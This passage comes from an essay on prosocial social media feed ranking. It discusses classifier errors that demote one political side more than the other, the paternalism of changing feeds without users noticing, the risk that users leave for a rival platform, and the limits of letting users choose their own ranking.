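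In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady defends the diversified feed on the grounds that it is only meant to be more representative, not to promote good content. But according to Northwestern's own description, it also made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, and those categories involve judgments about content. Representativeness is also itself a value, since a feed could instead favour expertise, in which case a few accounts would deserve much more prominence than others.

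Keeping the existing ranking isn't neutral either. In 2023, X's ranking promoted conservative content and political activists. Piccardi considers it a misconception that engagement ranking and chronological order are the only choices.

### Classifier errors and political bias

People who agree on a value may still disagree with how a classifier applies it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 900. The ranker then demotes 135 posts, a third of them harmless. If the harmless posts divide equally between left and right, and the error rate is 3 per cent for one side and 7 per cent for the other, the ranker demotes about 14 harmless posts from one side and about 32 from the other. Overall accuracy doesn't show this imbalance, because it would be the same if the errors were evenly divided.

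The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows how such errors arise. Its team dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length, and dropped the profanity and flirtation classifiers because they flagged too many constructive posts. The team did not systematically check whether the output of the language model behind Diverse Approval matched the judgments of real Democrats and Republicans.

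Piccardi and colleagues found that their model's scores correlated highly with human judgments. The experiment affected readers from both parties equally, but a classifier could have that effect and still demote one side's posts more often. A platform should have people from both sides label a sample of posts, then compare the rate of wrongful demotion for each side.

### Paternalism and rivals

In the experiment on X, 74 per cent of participants said they had not noticed any effect of the extension on their experience. This makes the results more credible, because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their answers to suit the researchers. It would be less welcome in a product, because the platform would be influencing how users feel about a political party without their knowledge, even if for a good cause.

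Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that the team removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. Users could still find every post by scrolling. But demotion cut exposure to the targeted posts by 91 per cent, so for the people who wrote them it was little different from removal.

Platforms worry more that people will leave for a rival with a livelier feed. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but a platform might disagree. For somebody who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, a loss of 0.37 minutes is 1.2 per cent, about twelve times the typical gain in watch time at Kuaishou. Bluesky's results are more encouraging, but none of the experiments let users move to a competing feed that had kept its hostile posts. A rule that applied to all large platforms would reduce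 this risk, but it would also give regulators a say in political content.

### Letting users choose the ranking

Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked addresses the objection that ranking for social value is paternalistic, and tools for this already exist. A system by Kolluri and colleagues, described in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, using scores from language models. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps create and use such feeds. Princeton researchers are studying what happens when users get this control, according to Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026).

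Letting users choose their feed is less effective at producing social value, because the people who pick a calmer feed may already be the least hostile. If a ranking reduces the gap in users' feelings toward the two parties by 1.5 points for the one user in ten who chooses it, the average gap across all users falls by only 0.15 points. People may also choose feeds that flatter their own side, and the stated-preference ranking by Milli and colleagues showed users less content from the other side.

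Many people also say they prefer a chronological feed but use an algorithmic one. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 per cent. X offered both in 2023, yet most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had stayed on the default algorithmic feed. Even when people can choose from many rankings, whoever sets the default will probably decide what most of them see.
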